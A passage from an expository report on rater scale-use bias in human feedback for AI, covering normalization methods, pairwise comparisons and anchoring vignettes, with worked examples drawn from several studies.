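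Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference, usually because the exchange was too trivial to have a view about. In another 14, they judged that the person had probably made up a preference on the spot. For example, one participant gave an 87 and a 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. These categories depend on the researchers' reading of each case. But the repeated scores alone show that a developer cannot learn how someone uses a scale from two or three ratings.

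### Differences on some questions but not others

PRISM participants asked their own questions, so a group's low scores could come from asking harder ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), avoided this problem by drawing everyone's exchanges from the same pool. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, also through Prolific, and each person rated five exchanges about gender. The answers came from a language model without safety filters. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the answers varied widely.

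Participants used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to judge whether each answer was toxic, stereotyped, sensitive and open, emotionally aware, and helpful. Ali and colleagues then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others and the country constant. A dash means that they found no reliable effect:

| Raters | Toxic | Stereotyped | Sensitive | Emotionally aware | Helpful |
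|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | −18% | −21% | – | – | – |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | – | – | +28% | +27% | – |
| Black raters, compared with white raters | – | – | +58% | +44% | – |
| People aged 51–60, compared with younger people | – | – | – | – | −41% |

These percentages come from a regression for ordered answers, so they presumably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not points on the scale. If a white participant had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware, an otherwise similar Black participant would have a 59% chance.

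A greater willingness to agree among Black raters does not seem to explain the differences, although Bachman and O'Malley found such a tendency among young Black Americans decades ago. Someone who agrees with everything will agree both that an answer is sensitive and that it is toxic. Acquiescence should therefore have raised the ratings on all five questions, but Black raters gave higher ratings on only two.

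This argument does not rule out a combination of two effects. If Black raters thought better of the answers, they would rate them higher for sensitivity and lower for toxicity. If they were also readier to agree, both ratings would rise. The two effects would add up for sensitivity and cancel out for toxicity, which is what the table shows. This explanation is less likely, however, because helpfulness is also a favorable quality, so its ratings should have risen too. The explanation would hold only if Black raters thought the answers more sensitive but less helpful. That is possible, but it is simpler to conclude that they judged emotional tone differently.

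The lack of a reliable effect also doesn't prove that there was none. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers. The researchers may also have removed some of the people the test was meant to detect. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), they treated giving the same rating on all five questions, such as "strongly agree" throughout, as a sign of carelessness. Together with attention checks and a minimum completion time, this check excluded about a quarter of recruits. Such screening is sensible, but it also removes the people with the strongest tendency to agree, and it would hide a group difference if one group had more of them.

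The results for men are easier to interpret. Men saw less toxicity and stereotyping than women did but rated the other three qualities about the same. A general reluctance to agree would have lowered all five ratings, and a generally favorable attitude would have raised the other three. Since every exchange was about gender, the most likely explanation is that men and women disagreed about what was offensive.

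Ali and colleagues also suggest an explanation for Black raters' higher scores, citing research in which Black Americans paid closer attention to emotional nuance when using AI. But closer attention could just as easily make raters more critical, so it doesn't explain the higher scores.

Whatever caused the differences, they carried over into trained models. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on each group's ratings and had another language model score the results. Models trained on white raters' ratings scored nearly 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings outscored those trained on conservatives' ratings by about the same amount. In both comparisons, the models trained on the higher ratings scored lower. Perhaps when raters see emotional awareness in many answers, training on their ratings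 does less to steer a model away from mediocre ones, but the researchers did not test this.

### Does a higher score mean a worse case?

Many ratings of AI measure harm instead of satisfaction, and they raise the same problem, since a 3 from one group may not mean the same thing as a 3 from another. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check this without assuming that each rater's scale is linear. The method checks whether a group's scores rise as cases get worse, which the paper calls responsiveness to severity.

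Their main data came from people who rated AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Experts following written guidelines had also labeled each image safe or unsafe. For each score, Mishra and colleagues work out what share of the images with that score the experts considered unsafe. Here is an invented example with two groups:

| Score given | Share unsafe, first group | Share unsafe, second group |
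|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |

In the first group, the share of unsafe images rises with every step up the scale, while in the second it is the same at scores of 1, 2 and 3. For each score, the method looks at every lower point on the scale and adds up how far the unsafe share has risen above the highest share reached by that point. For a score of 2, the first group gets (45 − 10) + (45 − 30) = 50 and the second gets (30 − 10) + (30 − 30) = 20. Adding these results across all scores and dividing by the largest possible total gives 0.57 out of 1 for the first group and 0.47 for the second.

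A second measure is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A group can do well on this measure and badly on the first if it separates safe images from unsafe ones but uses the middle scores interchangeably. Neither measure detects a group that adds a point to every score, because the results stay the same as long as the scale has room for the higher scores.

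Mishra and colleagues compared 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Groups of East Asian and Latinx raters did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Training a model to treat these raters' 3s as worse than their 1s would teach it a distinction that the experts' guidelines don't support.

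East Asian raters may use the middle of the scale inconsistently, or they may disagree with other raters about which mild cases are worse. A single response style is unlikely to explain the results for both ethnic groups, because earlier surveys found that East Asian respondents often favor the midpoint and Hispanic respondents favor the end points.

Mishra and colleagues repeated the analysis using the other groups' ratings as the standard instead of the experts' labels. The groups of Black raters now did worst on both measures, although they had not done worst against the experts' labels. Both analyses used the same ratings from these groups, so if they had been using the scale carelessly, they should have done badly against either standard. They seem instead to have disagreed with the other raters about which images were harmful. The researchers suggest that the experts' guidelines may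 have covered harms to marginalized groups more thoroughly than the crowd did.

Mishra and colleagues stress that their measures cannot explain why groups differ, and that developers shouldn't use them to exclude groups with low results. Choosing which raters to keep can change the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The half of the raters who scored similar requests more consistently gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. In 18.6% of cases, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful.

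The 13 points is the gap between the two equal halves, so removing the inconsistent raters changes the overall average by only half that, or between 6 and 7 points. The abstract of their paper mistakenly gives the change as 13 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters lean toward leniency. Scale use might explain part of this. A rater who scores nearly every dangerous request between 95 and 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than one who scores the same requests between 40 and 80. Filtering for consistency would then favor people who give high numbers, even if their judgment is no better. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not predict from someone's background whether the filter would remove them.

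### Do people in different countries answer the same question?

All of these comparisons assume that raters understand the question the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. This would violate measurement invariance. Checking whether people repeat their ratings won't reveal the problem, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will rate consistently. Researchers would need to compare how answers to several related questions correlate in each group, or ask raters what they meant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such tests but did not run any.

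No study seems to have measured satisfaction with one AI product in several countries and corrected for scale use, which would be the most direct evidence. The closest is an experiment with AI-generated music by Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*. They used a music generator to turn the words "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty" into short clips, which 140 people in Japan, 104 in Argentina and 117 in Italy rated in their own languages. Each person gave 36 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well clips matched the four tastes and words such as "happy", "sad", "hot" and "cold".

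| | Average rating | Share of ratings at 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.69 | 26% |
| Argentina | 1.98 | 48% |
| Italy | 1.97 | 47% |

Spanio and colleagues measure acquiescence by the average rating, which makes their Japanese listeners the most acquiescent. In Harzing's study of 26 countries, Japan was the least acquiescent. Using the average may explain the contradiction. Most ratings in the listening experiment were low, so avoiding the end points raises a person's average. Satisfaction ratings are mostly high, so the same habit lowers the average. Japanese users could therefore seem unusually enthusiastic where most ratings are low and unusually dissatisfied where most are high, even if they use the scale the same way.

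To correct for scale use, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided the result by the spread of that person's ratings. The overall difference between countries then disappeared, and they concluded that most of it had come from scale use. But the correction gives every person an average of zero, so it would have removed the difference even if Japanese listeners really had heard more sweetness, sadness and heat in the music.

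After the correction, countries still disagreed about which words fitted which clips, by about as much as before. For example, Argentine listeners tended to hear the "sour" clips as bitter and the "bitter" clips as sour. A habit of rating high or avoiding end points would not produce this swap.

In a part of the experiment closer to a product test, participants compared clips from the original generator with clips from a version trained further on matching music to tastes. They used a slider from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. The median was 5.6 in favor of the new version in Argentina, 5.2 in Italy and 5.0 in Japan. A preference for the middle of the scale could have hidden a weak Japanese liking for the new version, but it can't explain why participants in the other two countries preferred it. The groups also differed in age, averaging 27 in Japan and 42 in Argentina, so nationality may not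 be the whole explanation.

Spanio and colleagues also compared how the twelve words grouped together in each country, which is a rough test of measurement invariance. They used a coefficient that equals 1 when two groups' patterns are identical, and researchers usually require at least 0.95 to treat patterns as equivalent. The coefficient was 0.78 for Japan and Italy, 0.61 for Japan and Argentina, and 0.46 for Argentina and Italy. The exact values are uncertain because the study had little more than a hundred people per country, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Still, Argentina and Italy matched least even though they had almost the same average rating and the same share of end-point ratings, so a check for response styles alone would have suggested that their ratings were safe to compare.

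## Can normalizing each rater's scores, or asking for comparisons, remove the distortion?

Normalization adjusts each rater's scores using that rater's own average, spread or rank order. It removes the effects of habits such as rating everything high, but it also removes real differences in how satisfied people are and how strongly they feel. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids the rating scale but loses much of the same information.

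### Three ways to normalize

The simplest method, mean-centering, subtracts a rater's average from each of that rater's scores:

centered score = score − rater's average

Subtracting each rater's average from their scores corrects for a rater who adds two points to everything, because that rater's average is also two points higher. It doesn't correct for a rater who stretches the scale, since scores that range from 2 to 10 still span eight points after the subtraction. Economists who follow the same people over several years often make an equivalent adjustment. Benjamin and colleagues point out that it also misses changes in how a person uses the scale over time.

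To remove the stretcher as well, researchers divide by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. The result is a z-score:

z-score = (score − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

Percentile ranks go further and keep only the order of a rater's scores:

percentile rank = (number of lower scores + ½ × number of equal scores) ÷ number of the rater's other scores

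Converting each rater's scores to ranks corrects for raters who score everything higher or lower, raters who spread their scores more or less widely, and unequal steps between the points on a person's scale. It can't undo rounding, so two answers that both got an 8 remain tied.

The two earlier examples show the drawbacks of each method. In one, groups A and B are the same size and disagree about two styles of answer, X and Y. B prefers Y more strongly than A prefers X, but A spreads its scores four times as widely as B. In the other, group C gets worse service than group D but rates everything two points too high.

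| Method | Choice between X and Y | Gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | Y ahead by 0.25 | 3 points |
| Raw scores | X ahead by 0.625 | 1 point |
| Mean-centering | X ahead by 0.625 | None |
| Z-scores | Tie | None |
| Percentile ranks | Tie | None |

Mean-centering doesn't change the choice between X and Y, because the shifters had already canceled out. Z-scores remove A's extra influence, but they also give every rater +1 for the preferred style and −1 for the other, so B's gain of 1.5 points from Y counts the same as A's loss of 1 point.

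With only two scores per person, using z-scores amounts to counting votes, so Y wins only if group B makes up more than half of the raters. Y should win whenever B's share is above 40%, but on raw scores it wins only when that share is above 73%, so z-scores come closer to the truth in this example. If the two groups had used the scale identically, however, the raw averages would have been right and the z-scores would have introduced an error.

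For comparing C and D, all three methods are worse than no correction. Each gives every rater the same average, which erases the real gap of 3 points. The raw scores still showed a gap of 1. Normalizing each month's ratings separately would also hide progress over time. Even if group C's service improved every month, its average z-score would stay at zero.

### Why a rater's own scores are not enough

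If a person's report is a + b × satisfaction, where b is the stretcher and a contains the shifter, then

average report = a + b × average satisfaction

spread of reports = b × spread of satisfaction

A developer sees only the left-hand sides. A high average may come from a generous rater or from one who got good answers, and a wide spread may come from a large stretcher or from strong feelings. More ratings from the same person don't help, because the same a and b apply to each one. For this reason, Benjamin and colleagues object that standardizing each person's answers "confounds scale-use heterogeneity with true response heterogeneity".

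Z-scores do recover one thing exactly. Because a and b cancel,

z-score = (satisfaction − rater's average satisfaction) ÷ spread of rater's satisfaction

A z-score measures how pleased someone was compared with their own usual level. To compare z-scores between people, a developer has to assume that everyone has the same average satisfaction and the same spread.

That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Suppose groups A and B also rate a poor answer that gives everyone 3 points of satisfaction and a good one that gives everyone 7. True satisfaction then has nearly the same spread in both groups. A's preference for X is 0.68 standard deviations and B's preference for Y is 0.96, so Y correctly comes out ahead. Percentile ranks would still produce a tie, because each group ranks its preferred style one place above the other. But the z-scores are right only because the two extra answers please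 everyone equally, which researchers can't verify from the ratings alone.

*QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used z-scores in conditions that suit them fairly well. More than 70 native speakers of Chinese and English gave 15,768 ratings, from 1 to 5, to AI answers that varied in accuracy, wordiness, speed and delays. Each session contained 54 answers in random order with varied settings, so no one should have received much worse service than anyone else. Removing each rater's average, which the researchers did to "eliminate individual scaling bias", therefore probably discarded little real information. Dividing by the spread is riskier, because two participants' z-scores could look the same even if one really minded errors and delays twice as much as the other.

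The researchers also excluded raters as unreliable if their scores correlated at less than 0.5 with the raters' average. This check can remove people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones. If group B were a small minority, its members would rank the two styles in the opposite order from the average, and the check could discard them all.

### Harsh raters or bad translations?

Machine-translation researchers relied on z-scores for years. WMT, an annual conference that runs a competition between translation systems, adopted scores from 0 to 100 as its main method in 2017 and ranked the systems by their average z-scores. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes how a later change to the competition undermined this method.

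At first, a batch of about 100 sentences usually included some from every system, so a harsh rater lowered every system's scores about equally. In 2019 the organizers began to show raters whole documents so they could judge each sentence in context. A batch no longer had room for every system, so some raters could see more of the strong systems and others more of the weak ones.

Knowles illustrates the problem with batches of four sentences, each including one that a rater scores at 50:

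| Scores in the batch | Z-score of a 50 |
|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | +0.39 |
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

The z-scores are a fair correction if the first rater is harsh and the third is lenient. But if the first rater got worse translations, a system gets a higher z-score just because the other translations that rater saw were bad. It's impossible to tell which has happened unless the raters scored some of the same sentences.

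Knowles then tested the real rankings by deleting the ratings of either the worst or the best system. If z-scores removed only differences between raters, this should not change the order of the other systems. Deleting the worst system changed the order of the rest in 18 of the 25 rankings based on whole documents, and deleting the best changed it in 17. Of the 21 rankings based on separate sentences, deleting the worst system changed the order in 4, and deleting the best changed it in none. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems trading places.

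In the 2020 English-to-German ranking, Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations that raters had judged alongside the machines' and left the machines' raw scores unchanged. When Knowles divided the human scores by 1.5, a system called AFRL was significantly better than one called PROMT_NMT, but dividing them by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better than AFRL.

Z-scores did better in a later study from Google. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three professional translators mark the errors in each translation. They used these ratings to simulate many repeats of the same evaluation, and checked how often a repeat preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly the first time. Z-scores made the rankings more repeatable, especially when different raters saw different systems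 or when a few raters did most of the rating.

Having the same rater score every system's translation of a text helped more consistently than z-scores did. For English-to-German translation, it roughly doubled the chance that a repeat of the evaluation would rank the systems the same way. Riley and colleagues therefore strongly recommend this design and only weakly recommend z-scores. They also warn that a more repeatable ranking may be further from the true one.

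The two studies are compatible. The simulations assigned translations to raters at random, so no rater had a systematically worse set, and z-scores mostly removed differences between raters. Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions in their own languages, so some groups may get systematically worse answers. If a chatbot is good in English and poor in Swahili, English and Swahili users still both have an average z-score of zero. The best of the poor Swahili answers can then score as high as the best of the good English ones, and nothing in these scores would train a reward model to rate the English answers higher.

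Z-scores also cannot be computed for people whose ratings never vary, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero for them. WMT dropped such raters. A developer who did the same with thumbs ratings would lose every user who always approves, including those who are always satisfied.

### Fitting a line to each rater

PEBS, the method behind Raj's offsets and slopes for PRISM participants, also uses information from outside a rater's own scores. It fits each rater's line to the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone's choices. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS then pulls it toward the line for the whole population:

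final estimate = weight × rater's own estimate + (1 − weight) × population estimate

weight = τ² ÷ (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the real differences between raters, and V is the uncertainty in one rater's estimate. Raj finds τ² by taking the variance of all the fitted estimates and subtracting the average V, because some of that variance is noise. PEBS does this separately for the offset and the slope.

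In Raj's figures for PRISM, τ² for the offset was about 116 and the variance of a single rating around the population line was about 552, so V is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. The weight is therefore about 0.51 after five ratings and about 0.81 after 20. If someone's first five scores average 20 points above what the population line predicts, PEBS estimates that person's offset at about 10 points. If the pattern lasts for 20 ratings, the estimate rises to about 16 points.

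Raj compared ways of predicting scores that 1,394 PRISM participants had given but that the calibration had not used:

| Method | Typical error, out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

PEBS was the most accurate of the three, but its typical error was still more than 23 points. Its advantage over a single line fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, so some of what looked like a rater's habit may have been specific to one conversation.

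With about three ratings per person, PEBS was less accurate than a single line for everyone. With five or more, which many ordinary users never give, it was more accurate. Separate lines without the final adjustment needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line.

Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Correcting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting only the slopes. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's predictions so that they carried no information about the answers, so it came mainly from knowing which raters tend to give high scores.

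PEBS shifts and stretches each rater's scores without changing their order, so it did not make the reward model better at choosing between answers. The model picked the answer the person preferred in 68.3% of pairs both with and without the correction. But Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them. For a Mistral model, this raised accuracy in predicting the choices of people outside the training data by 12.9 percentage points.

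PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for the other 28.1%. Raj warns that it pulls people with few ratings most strongly toward the population's line. If those people come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, the method will make the groups look more like the majority than they are. Raj recommends checking for this when unusual raters matter to a decision.

### Does a flat slope mean a cautious rater?

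PEBS predicts the score a person will give, and for that it doesn't matter why the person's line differs from everyone else's. But the reason is important if a developer wants to remove the offset and slope to compare people's satisfaction.

If the reward model can't detect that a chatbot's answers in Swahili are stilted, Swahili speakers will give low scores to answers that the model rates highly, and PEBS will record this as a low offset. A developer who subtracted the offset would treat a justified complaint as a habit of rating harshly.

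Slopes raise a similar problem, since unusual tastes can flatten a rater's slope just as a habit of bunching scores can. If a developer saw a slope half as steep as usual and attributed it to bunching, they would double the differences between that person's scores. The person would then gain influence by disagreeing with the majority, whether or not they felt strongly.

Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to values, citing a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6, which means the slopes vary far more between raters than chance would produce. That rules out noise as the main cause, but it doesn't separate values from scale use, because people who always bunch their scores would also produce stable differences in slope. Raj acknowledges that the cultural and political content of these differences is still an open question. Until researchers answer it, dividing by the slope risks removing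 real differences in values.

Raj also tested PEBS on the PluriHarms ratings, which remove one of these ambiguities. The 100 raters gave 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, or one per person for every prompt. High or low offsets therefore can't come from having seen better or worse material. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, slightly more than in PRISM, so raters differ even when they judge the same things. They may still differ because some have stricter views about harm.

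### Choosing instead of scoring

Neither the shifter nor the stretcher affects which of two answers a person picks. By rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula, a developer can work out the difference in reward from many such choices:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share who choose A ÷ share who choose B)

The model uses agreement among people's choices to measure how much better one answer is than another. This assumes that their choices vary when the answers are similar in quality and agree when one is much better.

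When groups A and B are equally large, half of all raters choose X and half choose Y, so neither style leads. If B makes up 45% of raters, X leads by 0.2, even though Y produces more total satisfaction. Comparisons therefore give the same result here as z-scores based on two ratings, because they count how many people prefer each style and do not measure how much each person gains.

Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) provide evidence in *Rating versus ranking* that rankings avoid response styles in practice. They asked MBA students to rate, on a seven-point scale, the importance of job features such as high earnings or security. The same students also read short scenarios about management and ranked the best three of several responses. In one scenario, the student's superior makes a technical mistake in front of clients, and the possible responses include correcting it politely and saying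 nothing until later.

The researchers then grouped 20 countries by the similarity of their answers. The rankings produced groups much like those in earlier research on culture, with the United States closest to Ireland and Canada, and the four English-speaking Western countries in a tight cluster. In the ratings, the United States was closest to Malaysia, followed by Greece and Thailand. Harzing and colleagues conclude that the groups based on ratings mainly reflected response style.

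This is suggestive, but the two formats covered different subjects. Countries may be similar in how their managers handle conflict but differ in what their workers want from a job. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using both formats for the same subject, with different people answering each.

They also tested a simpler remedy, a longer scale. Undergraduates in an earlier survey had used a five-point scale, and the MBA students used a seven-point one. In the 16 countries common to both surveys, the share of midpoint answers fell from 21% to 13% and the share of end-point answers from 28% to 23%. Some of this drop is expected because a longer scale has more points to choose from, but countries also differed less in how often they used the midpoint and end points. Agreement exceeded disagreement by about 57 percentage points on both scales. A longer scale may therefore reduce differences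 in midpoint and end-point use, but it does little about a general tendency to rate high.

Rankings do not solve every problem of comparing countries. When students answered in English instead of their own language, differences between countries shrank by 31% for the rankings and 32% for the seven-point ratings, though these figures come from different statistical tests and are only roughly comparable. People cannot favor the midpoint or the extremes of a scale when they rank options, so some of the effect of language must have another source, such as how well people understood the options.

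### Are comparisons less biased?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, compared scores and comparisons mathematically. They studied a system that sees a situation, picks one action and tries to earn the highest reward. In their model, a rater's scores rise with the true reward but distort its size and contain random noise.

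One of their examples is a rater who, on average, reports the square of the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03, which noise can easily hide. In the worst case, the system's losses from bad choices then shrink only with the fourth root of the number of ratings, so halving the losses takes 16 times as much data. With unbiased comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, four times as much data is enough.

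Comparisons have an advantage over ratings only if they are unbiased. The advantage disappeared when Ji and colleagues gave the comparisons the same distortion as the ratings. In a simple case with two actions, comparisons needed at least as much data as ratings unless the ratings were very noisy.

Ji and colleagues infer that real comparisons probably contain less bias, since methods based on them have worked well in practice. This inference is reasonable, but those methods could have worked for other reasons, and the paper doesn't measure bias in real people. Its model also applies one distortion to all the feedback, so it doesn't cover groups that distort their ratings in different ways.

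### What a choice leaves out

Comparisons don't measure how satisfied people are, since people can consistently choose the better of two bad answers. Suppose groups C and D both prefer a new version of the chatbot to the old one in 70% of cases. The developer has good evidence that the new version is better for both groups, but can't tell from the comparisons that C started out 3 points behind D or that it remains behind.

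Comparisons also lose most of the information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets contain only one choice per pair anyway, so the share of raters who prefer each answer can't be measured for any given pair.

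Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model a person would like best. Suppose one model corrects a medical error, which adds 100 units of satisfaction, while another makes small improvements on two other questions, each adding 0.2 units. The second model wins on two questions out of three, though the first is far better overall. Such trade-offs do occur in training. In one run, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples, and the fit to people's choices got worse on 27% of them while it improved overall.

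One remedy is to ask how much money a person would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labelers made over 25,000 such judgments and said it took only 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures got a value of 6.34, while replacing an answer about the nuclear family with a more formal and informative one got 0.13.

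A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a mean squared error 56% smaller than that of a model trained on choices. The test favors the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict. But training on the amounts would not have helped if the labelers had named them at random, so the amounts contain information that choices lack.

The labelers didn't actually pay, and money is an imperfect scale for comparing people because a dollar matters less to someone rich. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between labelers by dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This is harmless for their stated aim of serving a single set of preferences, the developer's. But it would bring back the problem with z-scores if it were used to weigh one group of users against another. A labeler who offered twice as much as everyone else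 for every improvement would end up with the same adjusted amounts as they did, whether that labeler was rich, careless with imaginary money, or really cared twice as much.

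## How do anchoring vignettes work, and do their assumptions hold?

Normalization can't separate scale use from satisfaction because it works only with each rater's own scores. Researchers can separate them by having everyone rate the same thing. An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented person or case that all respondents score on the scale they use for themselves, so differences in the scores reveal differences in scale use. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method for surveys that compare countries. The method has reversed some well-known comparisons between groups, but it depends on two assumptions that are hard to test for something as broad as satisfaction with life.

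### Placing a self-rating among the vignettes

Suppose a survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), and then asks them to rate two invented people, John and Carry. John is a 63-year-old widower who still thinks about his wife a lot. Heart trouble has forced him to stop working and he has no money for extras, but his children and grandchildren visit regularly. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with painful arthritis. She owns her house, has many friends and regularly goes on vacation with some of them. John and Carry come from a real European survey, but these answers are invented:

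| Respondent | John | Carry | Own life | Place among the vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mette | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Paolo | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lena | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Tomas | 4 | 2 | 3 | Unclear |

The simple version of the method replaces each person's self-rating with its place among their vignette ratings. The place is 1 for a self-rating below John's, 2 for one level with John's, 3 for one between John's and Carry's, 4 for one level with Carry's, and 5 for one above Carry's. Mette rates her life higher than Paolo rates his, but she puts herself between John and Carry (3), while Paolo puts himself level with Carry (4). If Mette and Paolo have the same idea of how satisfied John and Carry are, Paolo is more satisfied than Mette.

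Lena gave John and Carry the same rating, so her 3 could mean she is level with John, level with Carry, or somewhere in between. If she had given herself a 4, the tie would not have mattered, because she would have been above both. Tomas rated John above Carry, the reverse of what the researchers intended. The method treats misordered vignettes as tied, so researchers learn almost nothing from his 3. He may have been careless, or he may think a visiting family is worth more than friends and vacations.

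More vignettes allow finer distinctions, since J vignettes create 2J + 1 places, but they also create more chances for ties. Vignettes are most useful when they are close to the respondents' own levels. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a set of answers to common questions about the method, gives the example of a vignette about a person who can run 500 miles in a day, which would not help measure anyone's mobility. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) presents methods for choosing vignettes and analyzing the answers.

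If the scale is fine enough and each person's reporting function is a straight line, two vignettes reveal more than a place in the order:

position = (self-rating − rating of first vignette) ÷ (rating of second vignette − rating of first vignette)

The subtraction removes the shifter and the division removes the stretcher. In the earlier example, members of groups A and B report 2w − 5 and 0.5w + 3 when their satisfaction is w. If the vignettes describe satisfaction of 4 and 7, members of A rate them 3 and 9, and members of B rate them 5 and 6.5. Someone in A who reports a 7 is two-thirds of the way from the first vignette to the second, and someone in B who reports 6.25 is five-sixths of the way. Their true levels are 6 and 6.5, so their positions relative to the vignettes are in the right order, although their reports were not.

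### Two assumptions

Response consistency means that each person uses the answer categories the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. Mette and Paolo can have different standards, but each must apply one standard throughout. The assumption would fail if people who feel inferior to others held themselves to a higher standard than the people in the vignettes.

Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level in a vignette, on the same single dimension, apart from random error. King and colleagues found a violation of this assumption while preparing questions about health. They considered asking about the health of a person who can run 20 kilometers. In interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometers.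 They would have interpreted a description meant to represent excellent health as one of poor health.

### A model with movable cut-points

King and colleagues also developed a statistical version that needs only some respondents to rate the vignettes. It treats each answer as a range on a continuous underlying scale, with cut-points between the ranges. In their example, a survey asks people whether they are young adults, middle-aged or elderly. "Elderly" might begin at 40 in a country where people die young and much later in a rich one, so researchers who didn't know the cut-points could conclude that the wrong country had the older population.

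In the model, a person gives answer k if the level they perceive lies between cut-points k − 1 and k. The cut-points depend on the person's characteristics, V, such as country, age and education:

first cut-point = γ₁ × V

cut-point k = cut-point k − 1 + e^(γₖ × V)

The γs are the effects of those characteristics on the cut-points. The exponential is always positive, which keeps the cut-points in order.

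A group's high self-ratings could reflect high satisfaction or low cut-points. Vignettes separate the two because the model gives each vignette the same level of satisfaction for everybody. If people in one country rate the vignettes higher than people in another, the model estimates lower cut-points for the first country. It then applies those cut-points to self-ratings, a step that assumes response consistency.

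In 2002, 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico rated how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. They also used the scale to rate the people in five vignettes, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose neighbors are about to vote in a candidate who has promised to help, to Moses, who can't vote and thinks that nobody in government cares. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. After controlling for age, sex and education, China was 0.67 standard deviations ahead. After adjusting for the vignette ratings as well, Mexico was 0.36 standard deviations ahead. 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's.

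The statistical version corrects for the habits of groups, not of individuals. Two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same cut-points, even if one always gives high ratings. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, a study from Qatar, criticizes vignette research for neglecting such differences within a single culture. Neglecting them would matter less when comparing group averages than when comparing two people. The simple version corrects each person's rating, but everyone has to rate the vignettes.

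Another limitation, according to Benjamin and colleagues, is that researchers have developed the method only for scales with a few possible answers. Results from such scales can depend on untestable assumptions about how satisfaction is distributed among people who give the same answer.

### Where correction changed the conclusion

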